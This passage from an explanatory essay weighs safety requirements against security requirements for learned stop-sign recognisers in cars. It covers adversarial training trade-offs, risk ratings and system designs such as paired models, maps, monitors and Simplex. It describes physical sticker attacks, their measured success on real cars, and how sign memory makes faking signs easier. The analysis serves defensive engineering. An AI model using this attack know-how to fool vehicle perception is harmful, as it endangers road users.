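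P(sign missed) = sum over k from 7 to 12 of C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k) < 0.0002

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The largest p that satisfies this is about 0.124. Pai rounds down to 0.1, for which the formula gives about 5 missed signs in 100,000. A demanding limit on the system has become a fairly mild one on the model, which may fail on one image in ten.

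However, successive images of the same sign look almost alike, so they are not independent. Pai accepts this, but replies that he uses independence only to set the requirements, and that engineers must test the detector on realistic image sequences. His reply holds as long as they also test the limit on whole approaches, which is among his requirements. If a detector failed on either all 12 images of a sign or none, a failure rate of one image in ten would mean one missed sign in ten, about 2,000 times the calculated rate. A sticker is likely to cause such failures because it stays on the sign for the whole approach.

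Pai does not cover attacks. He assumes that processing the images before they reach the detector adds no adversarial changes, and he leaves robustness to future work. He also leaves out false alarms, which he acknowledges makes his requirements too optimistic. For robustness, he suggests setting aside part of the permitted error rate, perhaps based on how often abnormal inputs cause failures. For stickers, engineers would need to know how often people put them on signs.

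Simulation can also be used to derive a component's requirements from those of the whole system. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2023) simulates a complete system to find how well its perception must perform for the system to stay safe, and tests the method on aircraft collision avoidance. Carmakers could derive the 2% limit in a similar way. To derive the 25% limit, they would have to include an attacker in the simulation and decide how often attacks occur.

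Wording a robustness requirement is less of a problem. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) proposes writing it as an ordinary performance requirement plus the conditions under which it must hold, such as a stated amount of camera noise. "The recogniser misses no more than 25% of signs with stickers on up to a tenth of their face" has this form. But testers can set camera noise to the stated level, whereas Model B's 20% reflects only the stickers they happened to find.

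The first assumption therefore holds for ordinary signs if engineers do the work that Pai describes. For attacked signs, they can write a requirement and show that a model fails it, but they cannot fully show that a model meets it. They also have no derivation for the number in the requirement.

### Seeing the conflict in advance

Engineers can add up the delays on a brake network before buying any chips, but they have to train and test Models A and B to learn their miss rates.

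Perception teams often lack firm requirements until late in development. In interviews for *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), practitioners described requirements for learned functions as abstract and of little help to developers. Carmakers and their suppliers "discovered" the true operating conditions together as they built the system. Such a team cannot compare its safety and security limits at the start because it does not yet have them.

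A security team can still know that a conflict is likely, because adversarial training has reduced accuracy in many experiments. For less familiar combinations, *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) describes a way to predict whether two defences will interfere with each other in one model, without training it. Engineers check whether the defence applied later removes something the earlier one relies on, or overrides its changes. For example, some companies make faint alterations to their training pictures so that they can later recognise models trained on them. Adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to faint alterations, so the two defences should conflict.

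The predictions had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for conflicting and compatible combinations) of 90% on eight combinations that others had studied and 86% on 30 that Duddu and colleagues tested themselves. A simpler rule, which treats defences as compatible if they act at different stages of development, scored 40% and 36%.

This is a useful warning, but the engineers on the stop-sign project need more than a yes or no. If adversarial training had raised the share of missed ordinary signs from 1% to only 1.9%, Model B would have met both limits, with no conflict to resolve. Small trial models can give an early estimate, much as Bartoldson and colleagues used smaller networks to forecast the performance of larger ones. The engineers can then predict that there will be a trade-off between the requirements, and perhaps its rough size, but they need the finished models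 to know whether both limits can be met.

### Ranking the two risks

Suppose a share q of all the stop signs the car meets carry hostile stickers. The share of signs that each model misses overall is then

Model A: 0.01 × (1 − q) + 0.60 × q

Model B: 0.03 × (1 − q) + 0.20 × q

If every miss is equally harmful, Model B is better when its total is lower:

0.40 × q > 0.02 × (1 − q), or q > 0.02 / 0.42 = 1/21

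If 100 of 2,100 signs carry stickers, Model A misses 20 ordinary signs and 60 stickered ones, while Model B misses 60 ordinary signs and 20 stickered ones, so each misses 80. Model B misses fewer signs overall when more than 1 in 21 carry stickers, and Model A misses fewer when the share is lower.

A TARA does not provide q, because it rates the effort an attack requires and not how often attacks occur. Pavlitska and colleagues rated the feasibility of a sticker attack as "medium", which is compatible with one sign in ten being attacked or one in ten million.

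Engineers also cannot use the rating as a rough estimate of q, because it changes for reasons that have little to do with frequency. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* examines an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a car's check on its own software. Under the standard's points method, the same step can receive any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on whether somebody has published the technique and what access the attacker has. Published knowledge alone can change the total for such attacks by up to 16 points, although the "medium" band is only 6 points wide. If the impact is major, the risk value then ranges from 1 to 4 on a five-point scale.

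Under the method based only on means of access, the sticker attack's feasibility would be very low if the team classed it as physical and medium if they classed it as coming from nearby.

Researchers looking for a better measure of attacks on learned components have run into the same gap. In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) built a framework for measuring the security of machine learning in autonomous vehicles, but could not express the attacker's effort as a single value, so users have to interpret four values separately. *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models* (Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues, 2020), from Volkswagen and the testing company Neurocat, produces single indicators by weighting the estimated damage in each scenario by the scenario's likelihood. The method covers both adversarial and random changes, and it has the same structure as the sum above. Engineers could take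 the likelihood of fog from weather records, but they would have to make up the likelihood of a sticker attack.

A sceptic could reply that we only need to know whether q is above 1 in 21, not its exact value. If nearly 5% of all stop signs carried hostile stickers, it would be a national scandal, so the share is surely far lower and Model A is the better choice. This argument is good as far as it goes, and it is the kind of sensitivity analysis that Johnson and Kelly recommend.

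However, the threshold of 1 in 21 depends heavily on the assumption that a missed sign does equal harm with or without an attack. Shahbeigi and Hawkins point out that missing a speed-limit sign matters less on an empty road than on a busy one, and an attacker can choose the busy one. If a missed sign did ten times as much harm when it was under attack, the threshold would fall to about 1 in 201. The choice of model could also change q, since a recogniser that fails on 60% of attacked signs is a more rewarding target than one that fails on 20%.

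Model A may be better overall, but it misses 60% of attacked signs, and the security requirement allows at most 25%. The ranking might give the company a reason to waive the requirement, but it doesn't help the company meet it.

### Changing one property at a time

When engineers add an authentication code to a brake message, they can list the effects: a few more bytes, a few milliseconds of delay and a key to manage. The code does not affect unrelated properties, such as how fast the brake pads wear. Retraining an image recogniser, however, changes weights that affect its answer to every picture.

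Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *Conflicting Interactions among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, measured how far such side effects can reach. They combined adversarial training with three ways of proving who owns a model or its training data:

- **Watermark:** The owner adds 100 unrelated pictures with arbitrary labels to the training data. A stolen copy of the model gives the same odd answers to those pictures.
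- **Marked data:** The owner makes faint changes to a tenth of the training pictures. A model trained on them later does measurably better on the marked versions than on the originals.
- **Dataset inference:** The owner compares how far the training pictures and other pictures lie from the model's decision boundary. A model derived from the owner's shows a similar difference.

They trained over 1,000 models on handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and the CIFAR-10 photographs, repeating the training five times for each single measure and ten times for each pair. They counted a pair as conflicting if it lowered clean or robust accuracy by more than 10 percentage points or made proof of ownership too weak. For the marked data, too weak meant a measured difference below 0.01.

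| Pictures | Robust accuracy, adversarial training alone | Robust accuracy with watermark | Marked-data signal alone | Marked-data signal with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95% | 88% | 0.284 | 0.001 |
| Clothing | 69% | 51% | 0.191 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 65% | 0.202 | 0.003 |

Adversarial training removed the signal from the marked data. Watermarked models still gave the watermark's answers at least 97% of the time under adversarial training, but they lost robustness. Szyller and Asokan had suspected instead that the watermark would become harder to embed. On CIFAR-10, 100 watermark pictures among 50,000 were enough to cut robust accuracy by 17 points. Those pictures showed German road signs, which are not among the classes in CIFAR-10. Dataset inference did not conflict with adversarial training, but it sometimes identified an innocent party's model as stolen.

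They then tried to remove the conflicts. Weakening one measure either helped the other too little or gave up too much protection. Next, they applied adversarial training only to the ordinary training pictures and trained the watermark separately. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65% to 69%, still 13 points below the level without a watermark, and made no difference on the clothing pictures.

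The same repair, separate training, worked much better for the conflict between watermarks and differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any single training example. Private training had reduced recognition of the watermark from 97% to 36% on digits, and separate training brought it back to 97%. On CIFAR-10, separate training raised recognition from 12% to 67%. It is debatable whether a model trained this way still has its full privacy guarantee.

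These tests used small networks and small images, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to a car. The robust accuracy of 82% on CIFAR-10 is higher than the best on the RobustBench leaderboard, which suggests that the attack was weaker or more restricted. The drop in robust accuracy between two models under the same attack is therefore more informative than either model's score. Szyller and Asokan doubt that larger models would remove the conflicts with adversarial training, because their models already fitted the training data well, but they did not test this.

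In the stop-sign project, a measure unrelated to road safety could undo a settlement between the safety and security teams. Suppose a supplier adds a watermark to Model B to deter theft. If the watermark raised the share of missed attacked signs from 20% to 26%, Model B would fail both limits, though neither team had asked for the change. Szyller and Asokan warn that such conflicts are more likely when different companies gather the data, train the model and deploy it. They want suppliers to say in advance which kinds of training their products are incompatible with.

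Some changes do little harm. In every combination tested, clean accuracy stayed close to that of the models with a single protection, and the detectors that Li, Zhu and colleagues hardened against patches lost less than a point on clean photographs. Engineers can measure the effect of each change and reject those that do too much harm. But they learn the bound on that effect from the finished model, and it holds only for that model, whereas with the brake message they know the bound before they start.

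### Keeping the evidence

Suppose the carmaker has driven with Model A for a year and then switches to Model B. In a test on 10,000 ordinary signs, Model A misses 100 and Model B misses 300. At least 200 of Model B's misses, and possibly all 300, are signs that Model A recognised. A year of correct stops at a junction with Model A therefore does not show that the car will stop there with Model B.

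The test pictures survive even though the results do not, and in this respect a learned component is easier to handle than a brake. A team can run a new model on all its stored pictures overnight, while new brakes have to go back on a test track. The expense lies in collecting the pictures. Pai uses a standard formula for how many independent samples a test needs:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and the true error rate, and δ is the accepted chance that the gap is larger. (Both letters meant something else in earlier formulas.) For Pai's sign detector, with a gap of 0.012 and a chance of 1 in 1,000, the formula requires 26,393 images. It requires about 38,000 signs to show that a model with a measured miss rate of 1% has a true miss rate below the 2% limit. Pai notes that the formula is pessimistic and that other methods may need fewer.

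The team can reuse those 38,000 signs for Model B only if the developers have not used them to train or select it. Otherwise they may have chosen a model that happens to do well on those signs, and its score will overstate how well it performs on others. The test becomes less reliable each time a project adjusts the balance between accuracy and robustness and checks the result on the same signs.

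Evidence about attacks is harder to reuse. A sticker designed to fool Model A may have little effect on Model B, so testers have to search for new stickers. A mathematical proof of robustness would make this search unnecessary, but such proofs do not yet scale to the networks that perception systems use.

Interviews suggest that retesting often falls behind in practice. Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers in automotive perception between March and June 2025 for *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*. They found that teams retrain models and change sensors faster than they update and recheck their requirements. This leaves them with safety evidence for an older version of the system and a backlog of tests. Most of the organisations were in the Swedish car industry, and the study does not measure how long the backlogs are.

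So the fifth assumption fails for the results, holds for well-kept pictures of ordinary signs, and mostly fails for attacks. Good automation can make the loss tolerable for safety, but skilled people have to repeat the security work for every new model.

### Keeping the settlement valid

The company might choose Model B, accepting that it misses 3% of ordinary signs in exchange for better protection. Six months later, somebody could publish a sticker that makes Model B miss 30% of attacked signs. Model B would then fail the security limit as well. If the new sticker works no better on Model A than the old ones did, Model B would be the better choice only when more than 1 in 16 signs are attacked, up from 1 in 21. The cars would not have changed, but the company would be getting less protection in return for the extra missed signs.

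The TARA behind the decision may have understated the risk. Evaluators who certify smart cards rate the effort to discover an attack separately from the effort to repeat it once the method is known. As *Automotive Hardware Attacks* points out, ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction, so a rating may reflect only the first attacker's effort.

The safety side changes too. Pai warns that a detector's miss rate can drift as its surroundings change, so engineers have to state how long they expect those surroundings to stay the same. One of Saeeda and Abraham's interviewees said that Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, once set the only tests to consider, but that individual countries are now adapting them. Another expected risk analyses to produce different scores as methods and tools evolve.

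Brake settlements also become outdated, and the standards allow for this. Under ISO/SAE 21434, a company that retains a risk on the basis of assumptions records its reasons as a "cybersecurity claim", which it can then monitor. The stop-sign team could record "no known sticker makes Model B miss more than 25% of signs" as such a claim and reopen the decision if the claim proved false. For requirements in general, Saeeda and Abraham similarly recommend keeping a register of overdue checks and updating safety cases whenever engineers retrain the model.

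This is a good reply if someone is looking for such stickers. Public vulnerability databases do not cover them, so the company would have to keep attacking its own model for as long as the cars are on the road. The settlement can stay valid if the company does this and gives the decision a review date and a budget.

### How perception teams decide

Saeeda and Abraham asked about changing requirements, not about conflicts between accuracy and robustness, but two answers contain rules for choosing between models. A machine-learning engineer said that a new version may get worse in some respect if this is "justified by an improvement somewhere else" that may matter more. A solution architect at a carmaker described calculating accuracy in every scenario and taking the worst result.

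These rules can lead to different choices between the two recognisers. The worst-scenario rule selects Model B, because its worst figure is 20% and Model A's is 60%. The engineer's rule allows a switch from A to B, which loses 2 points on ordinary signs and gains 40 on attacked ones, but it also allows a switch from B to A if the team cares mostly about ordinary driving. The choice under the engineer's rule therefore depends on which improvement the team considers more important.

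These two remarks suggest that engineers already settle such questions informally, model by model, and that colleagues could reach opposite decisions without noticing that they follow different rules. Two remarks are not enough to show how the industry as a whole works.

Other studies report expectations and advice more than decisions. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), 68% of the participants expected security practices to affect a model's accuracy most, while 16% named the time it takes and 16% its overall performance. The researchers asked this to learn why companies do not adopt such practices. A team that expects to lose accuracy may never train a Model B, leaving the conflict unnoticed and unresolved.

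*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists accuracy versus robustness among the most common trade-offs in securing machine learning, and treats it as a decision for each organisation. It recommends frameworks from the US standards institute NIST and the research organisation MITRE, but adds that they require a level of training that is often missing. The National Academies likewise find a gap in the science and practice of understanding trade-offs among a learned component's qualities. None of these works follows a team as it chooses between a more accurate and a more robust model, so they do not show how often the choice arises or who makes it.

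### The case that the old procedures suffice

A defender of the existing procedures could first argue that conventional software already has many of these problems. Nobody knows how often attackers will forge brake messages, security patches invalidate safety evidence, and newly published attacks make old risk ratings outdated. If companies can tolerate this in conventional software, the defender could say, they can also tolerate it in a recogniser.

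The standards also describe how to get from the acceptable risk of a car to the tests for a model. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* explains that engineers working under ISO 21448 first choose a principle for accepting risk, such as that the automated function must be no more dangerous than a competent human driver. They then turn it into measurable targets for each class of driving scenario. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for the AI system itself. If the model cannot meet them, the problem goes back to the engineers responsible for the whole system. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating a battery's charge, describes this as repeated feedback between the AI system and the safety concept around it.

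There is some evidence that the path works. The paper on holistic evaluation describes a hands-off driving function that might switch on outside the conditions it was designed for. An ordinary HARA assigned this no ASIL because the driver remains responsible for the car. The SOTIF analysis still identified a hazard that could cause severe injuries, and led to further safety requirements.

The defender's main argument is that the company never had to rank the two risks. It set a limit for each, and each model fails one of them, so the correct result is to reject both models. The company needs the discipline to enforce its requirements, but it doesn't need an attack rate, a theory of why accuracy and robustness conflict, or a new standard.

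This last argument is right, and it answers much of the criticism. The procedures were never meant to guarantee that a suitable model exists. If none does, a company that follows them will find that out by training and testing its candidates, which is far better than unknowingly putting an inadequate model in a car.

The simple rule of rejecting both models is only as well justified as the weaker of its two limits. Engineers can derive the 2% limit from a safety objective by a method like Pai's, and defend it to a manager who wants to ship. They cannot derive the 25% limit in a comparable way, because nobody can say how many attacks to expect. If the manager asks why that limit could not be 60%, which Model A would meet, the security team can offer only its judgement.

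The defence is also stronger for some components than for others. The battery study relies on ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 alone, on the grounds that they are sufficient for a system without complex sensors. The security limit matters far more for a recogniser that processes images of public streets, because a passer-by can hold a printed pattern in front of the camera.

If the company holds to both limits, the rejected models go back to the system engineers. The engineers cannot wait for a third model that may take years, so they have to ask whether the rest of the car can make up for what Model A or Model B lacks.

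## Resolving the conflict in the system around the model

The car has to stop at the sign, but it doesn't matter which part of the car detects it. If other parts catch some of the signs that a model misses, the two limits can apply to the car's sign detection as a whole. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) allows this. It tells engineers to consider redundancy and human oversight when they set the requirements for a learned component. In cancer screening, for example, the requirements for a model that reads X-rays depend on how closely a clinician checks its output.

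Every added part also makes errors of its own, so a design that settles the original conflict can start another.

### Two models side by side

The simplest addition to a system that uses one model is to run the other alongside it. Suppose the car runs Models A and B on the same camera pictures and stops if either reports a sign. It then misses a sign only when both models miss it, so its miss rate cannot be higher than that of either model alone. The car misses at most 1% of ordinary signs (Model A's rate), within the limit of 2%, and at most 20% of attacked signs (Model B's rate), within the limit of 25%.

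If the models failed independently, the car would miss only 0.60 × 0.20 = 12% of attacked signs. This calculation does not assume independence, because models trained on similar pictures tend to share weaknesses. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, printed patterns designed to hide a stop sign from one model and tested them outdoors on six others. The patterns hid the sign in an average of 39% of frames across three published methods.

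The pair of models works because each recogniser only has to output yes or no, and the car can act if either outputs yes. Using two models also means that a single set of weights no longer has to meet both requirements. The engineers instead have the more familiar problem of providing a processor fast enough to run both models, and they know how to calculate the speed required.

The new difficulty is that false alarms add up. Suppose the cap is 4 false alarms in 10,000 kilometres of ordinary driving, and over that distance Model A reports 2 signs that do not exist and Model B reports 3. Together they may report 5. If the car stopped only when both models agreed, there would be at most 2 false alarms, but it would miss at least 3% of ordinary signs and 60% of attacked ones. When either model can stop the car, it is also easier to fake a sign, because an attacker needs to fool only Model A,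 which was not trained to resist attacks.

### A map or a different sensor

Putting a sticker on a stop sign doesn't change a map of stop signs. If the car stops wherever Model B detects a stop sign or the map shows one, Model B's misses matter only at signs that the map lacks. If the map includes 80% of signs and Model B is equally likely to miss mapped and unmapped signs, the car would miss 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.6% of ordinary signs. But if Model B mostly misses new and temporary signs, which the map also tends to lack, the rate could stay close to 3%.

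The map helps less against attackers, who can choose a sign that is not on it. It therefore compensates better for Model B's ordinary errors than for Model A's weakness under attack.

An outdated map will also make the car stop for signs that no longer exist. An intruder who deletes signs from the map could affect every car at once, so the map needs its own cybersecurity goal. Engineers can meet this goal more easily than the one for stickers. A car can take several seconds to authenticate a map update without endangering anyone, whereas a brake message has to arrive within milliseconds.

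A map of junctions could also reduce the false alarms from the pair of models. Suppose the car accepts Model B's reports anywhere, but Model A's only near a junction on the map. It can then miss an ordinary sign only if Model A misses it or the map lacks the junction. If 0.5% of stop signs stand at junctions that are not on the map,

ordinary signs missed ≤ 1% + 0.5% = 1.5%

The car still misses at most 20% of attacked signs, even if the attacker fools Model A and corrupts the map, because a report from Model B alone is enough. If one of Model A's two false alarms occurs away from junctions, the total falls to at most 4, which meets the cap. A fake sign that fools only Model A can no longer stop the car on an open motorway.

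A different sensor helps less here than with obstacles. A printed pattern hardly affects a lidar, but a lidar can't read the sign and at best might make out its octagonal outline at short range.

Today's cars seem to rely on the camera to recognize signs. Wang and colleagues found 13 leading brands in the United States that offer sign recognition. The manuals and websites for 12 of them mentioned no source of information about signs other than the camera.

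### Cars that remember signs

To find out how well attacks work on real products, Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, giving five functions to attack. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed their attack patterns against two publicly available models. They used three published methods on each model, which gave six patterns for each type of sign.

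They drove each car past each altered sign three times, at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations of pattern and function never worked. The other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

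This is fairly reassuring about attackers who know nothing about the car they target, but less so for owners of the one vulnerable model or against an attacker with a copy of the recogniser. The slow speed also gave the cars more time to detect each sign than they would have on a road.

While looking for an explanation, the researchers discovered that some of the cars store signs in memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove on. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed the place where it had stood.

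Memory makes it harder to hide a sign but easier to fake one. To hide a sign, a pattern has to work throughout the approach, while a fake has to work only once. Suppose the approach contains m periods, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and an attack works in each period with probability f. If the periods are independent,

P(real sign stays hidden) = f^m

P(car stores a fake sign) = 1 − (1 − f)^m

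With f = 0.5 and m = 5, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time but succeeds with a fake one 97% of the time.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to measurements on research models. One attack method hid the sign in 57% of frames on average, but they estimated that it would hide the sign in only about 7% of whole approaches because it often failed at close range. Another team's method would hide signs in 45% of approaches and fake them in 88%. The estimates for hidden signs may be too low, since periods with the same sticker are not really independent.

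If the stop-sign car stored the signs it detected, the requirement for finding signs could be relaxed, because the recogniser would need to find each sign only once. The limit on false alarms would have to be stricter, because a false detection would stay in memory until the car had passed the spot. Engineers could require several detections before the car stores a sign, but this would make signs easier to hide than if one detection were enough.

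The tests on the four cars do not show that memory protected them. The only car without memory resisted all six stop-sign patterns, and the car that two of the patterns fooled had memory. Wang and colleagues call memory a potential major factor, and their evidence supports no stronger claim. Only two of the cars recognise stop signs, so the tests cannot separate the effect of memory from other differences between those two.

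### Monitors that reject unusual pictures

A monitor is a separate component that checks whether the car should trust the recogniser at that moment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* reports detailed figures for the monitor in SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a learned detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera picture. If it finds one, a second network compresses the picture and tries to rebuild it. This network learned from the same pictures as the detector, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the new picture is unlike those training pictures. In that case, SMIRK discards the detection and does not brake.

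The purpose of the monitor is to prevent braking for things that are not pedestrians, such as traffic cones. A separate team tested it on pictures that the developers had not used:

| | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per picture, within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

The detector alone broke the limit on false detections, but with the monitor it met both limits. The number of missed pedestrians rose almost eighteenfold, which was acceptable only because the limit on misses was so loose. The stop-sign project has a much tighter limit, which allows Model A's rate of ordinary misses to rise by only one percentage point.

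Of the roughly 2,760 additional misses across all distances, about 2,550 were pictures of a male road worker. The detector had recognised him almost every time, but the monitor probably rejected him because he differed from the people in the training pictures, which included no road workers.

A monitor for stickers would have a similar weakness, because a sign with snow or graffiti on it also looks unusual. The engineers would have to decide what the car does after a rejection. If it drives on, as in SMIRK, a sticker that sets off the monitor prevents braking just as effectively as one that fools the recogniser. (Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it, whatever later pictures show.)

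If the car slows down instead, it will often do so needlessly. At 10 pictures a second, a monitor that wrongly rejected 1 picture in 1,000 would slow the car every 100 seconds on average. Pranksters could also hold up traffic with a strange poster. An attacker can still search for a sticker that makes the recogniser err without triggering the monitor.

Other monitors check the driving conditions. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, designed one for the object detector in a car that parks itself. They use a hazard analysis and fault trees to find conditions in which the detector may fail, such as fog, rain and poor light. The car measures these conditions as it drives, and a probabilistic model combines them with evidence about the detector and its training data to produce a confidence score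 with its own margin of uncertainty. The stop-sign car could slow down when a low sun reduces the score. A sticker on a clear day would not change the score, so this kind of monitor supports only the safety requirement.

### A simpler controller that can take over

In the Simplex pattern, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, engineers pair a complex controller that they can't verify with a simple one that they can. The simple controller takes over when the complex one is about to do something unsafe.

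Perception Simplex applies this idea to obstacles. Its simple part uses a conventional algorithm on lidar measurements, and engineers can prove that the algorithm detects every obstacle that is tall enough for its distance:

y ≥ kx + b

Here y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. From this, engineers calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned part misses an obstacle, the simple part brakes to a full stop.

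Obstacle avoidance thus depends on a simple part that engineers can verify instead of on the learned model. But that part has no information about lanes, so it also stops the car for harmless objects in the next lane.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduced this unnecessary braking by letting the two parts share information. The simple part uses lane boundaries from the learned part to brake for obstacles in the car's own lane, only release the accelerator for those in a neighbouring lane, and ignore the rest. It also sends information about the obstacle to the learned planner, which can try to find a safe route before the simple part brakes.

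They simulated a learned part that failed to detect a stationary obstacle, with ten runs for each design and position:

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned part alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car stopped under both Simplex designs and did not finish the route. In a second simulator, whose planner could use the warning, the car finished the route in 29 of 39 runs.

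Bansal and colleagues prove that using lane information preserves the guarantee against missed obstacles, provided lane detection works and is independent of obstacle detection. By "independent" they mean only that neither function depends on the other's output, so a common cause can still make both fail. In their main tests, a single end-to-end driving model produced both outputs, so glare or an attack might well affect both.

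If both functions fail, the new design is riskier than Perception Simplex. Let f₁ be the chance that faulty lane detection makes the car's driving unsafe, f₂ the same for faulty obstacle detection, and f₃ the chance that faulty lane detection misleads the simple part. The chance of unsafe driving is then:

- Perception Simplex: f₁
- Synergistic Simplex: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃
- Learned part alone: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂

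With invented values of 0.2 for f₁ and 0.5 for the other two, the results are 20%, 40% and 60%. Bansal and colleagues point out that neither Simplex design offers a guarantee in this case. The lack of a guarantee may be acceptable if the double failure is a rare accident, but an attacker could try to cause it.

Neither design would help much with a missed stop sign. The lidar algorithm establishes that an obstacle exists but not what it is. The proof assumes that obstacles are stationary, so it would not cover a car crossing the junction.

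A simple rule similar to Simplex could still limit the harm. For example, the car might approach every junction on its map slowly enough for an attentive driver to stop in time. This rule protects equally well against low sun and stickers because it does not use the recogniser. But the car would also slow down at thousands of junctions where it has the right of way, which would annoy its owner and might surprise the drivers behind.

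### The safety argument

Whichever design they choose, the engineers have to justify it to reviewers. AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, helps them build a safety case for a learned component. It has six stages:

1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet.
2. Turn these into requirements that developers can test on a model.
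3. Collect the data and check that it is suitable.
4. Train the model and test it during development.
5. Verify the model on data that had no influence on its training.
6. Install it in the system and test the two together.

In the second stage, for instance, "identify pedestrians in their correct position" might become a rule that the box the model draws around each pedestrian can be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. Each stage ends with a piece of the argument and the evidence for it. If verification fails, the engineers may have to go back to the training, the data or even the requirements, as they did with Models A and B.

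AMLAS covers only the learned component. Engineers using it start from the system's safety requirements and state that they assume these are correct. The claim that a second model and a map make up for Model B's errors therefore belongs in the safety case for the whole car. Like ISO/PAS 8800, AMLAS covers resistance to stickers only if somebody has already made it a safety requirement.

SMIRK's developers completed all six stages of AMLAS and produced the 34 items of evidence it calls for. They had limited the system's task to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Their HARA identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something else. The limit on false detections is much stricter, which fits the fact that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses but has no chance to counteract sudden braking. In 25 simulated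 scenarios with a pedestrian, the car braked every time and avoided a collision in 23.

SMIRK is a worked example of a component that meets its requirements only because of the system around the model. But its safety case does not cover attacks, so it leaves open whether someone could trigger the monitor on purpose.

They also learned that the formula for choosing between trained models includes essential decisions about trade-offs, and that the whole team has to agree on it. In the stop-sign project, that team would have to include the security engineers.

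### A combined argument for the stop-sign car

Assurance 2.0, a newer approach to assurance cases, suits conflicts well because it includes objections in the argument. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, explain that engineers must either answer each objection, called a "defeater", or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. With the invented figures used here, a short argument for the stop-sign car could read:

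1. The car misses no more than 2% of ordinary stop signs and no more than 25% of attacked ones.
2. These limits conflict for the available models. Model A misses too many attacked signs, and Model B misses too many ordinary ones.
3. The car therefore uses both. It accepts Model B's reports anywhere and Model A's only near a junction on the map. It misses at most 1.5% of ordinary signs and 20% of attacked ones, and stops for at most 4 false signs in 10,000 kilometres.
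4. On the safety side, the company accepts that the car may miss up to 15 ordinary signs in 1,000. The driver can still brake but may react late.
5. On the security side, it accepts that the car may miss one attacked sign in five. Near junctions, a fake sign that fools only Model A will stop the car.

A reviewer could object that both models depend on the same camera, so an attacker who blinds it disables both. The argument above does not cover this attack, because its security limit applies only to stickers. The engineers could add a check that warns the driver when the camera stops delivering usable pictures, or record the attack as another accepted risk.

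Another objection is that the 20% reflects only the stickers that testers have found. The company can't remove this doubt, but it can say in advance what would make it reopen the decision:

- Somebody finds a sticker that makes Model B miss more than 25% of signs.
- The car misses more than 2% of ordinary signs in use, or its misses cluster in one kind of situation.
- More than 1% of stop signs turn out to stand at junctions that are not on the map.
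- The car stops for more than 4 false signs in 10,000 kilometres.
- A supplier changes the camera, the map or either model.

The last of these requires the supplier to announce its changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues warn in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that companies often depend on models that others can update without notice.

For ordinary misses, the engineers can collect evidence while the cars are on the road. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimate a learned component's reliability separately for each driving situation, such as rain at night. The component can run in "shadow mode", in which its outputs have no effect on the car. Each success or failure then updates the estimate for the situations in which it may have occurred. After n observations in a situation, the remaining uncertainty is

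u = W / (n + W)

where W is usually the number of possible outcomes. With two outcomes, 18 observations leave an uncertainty of 10%, and 1,998 leave 0.1%. The engineers can therefore tell whether the car performs badly in low sun or has simply not met enough signs there. Running two models helps with this too, because whenever only one of them reports a sign, the car can save the picture for someone to check.

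This method assumes that the failure rate within each situation is roughly constant. That is reasonable for rain but not for attacks, so the security half of the argument still depends on testers who keep attacking Model B.
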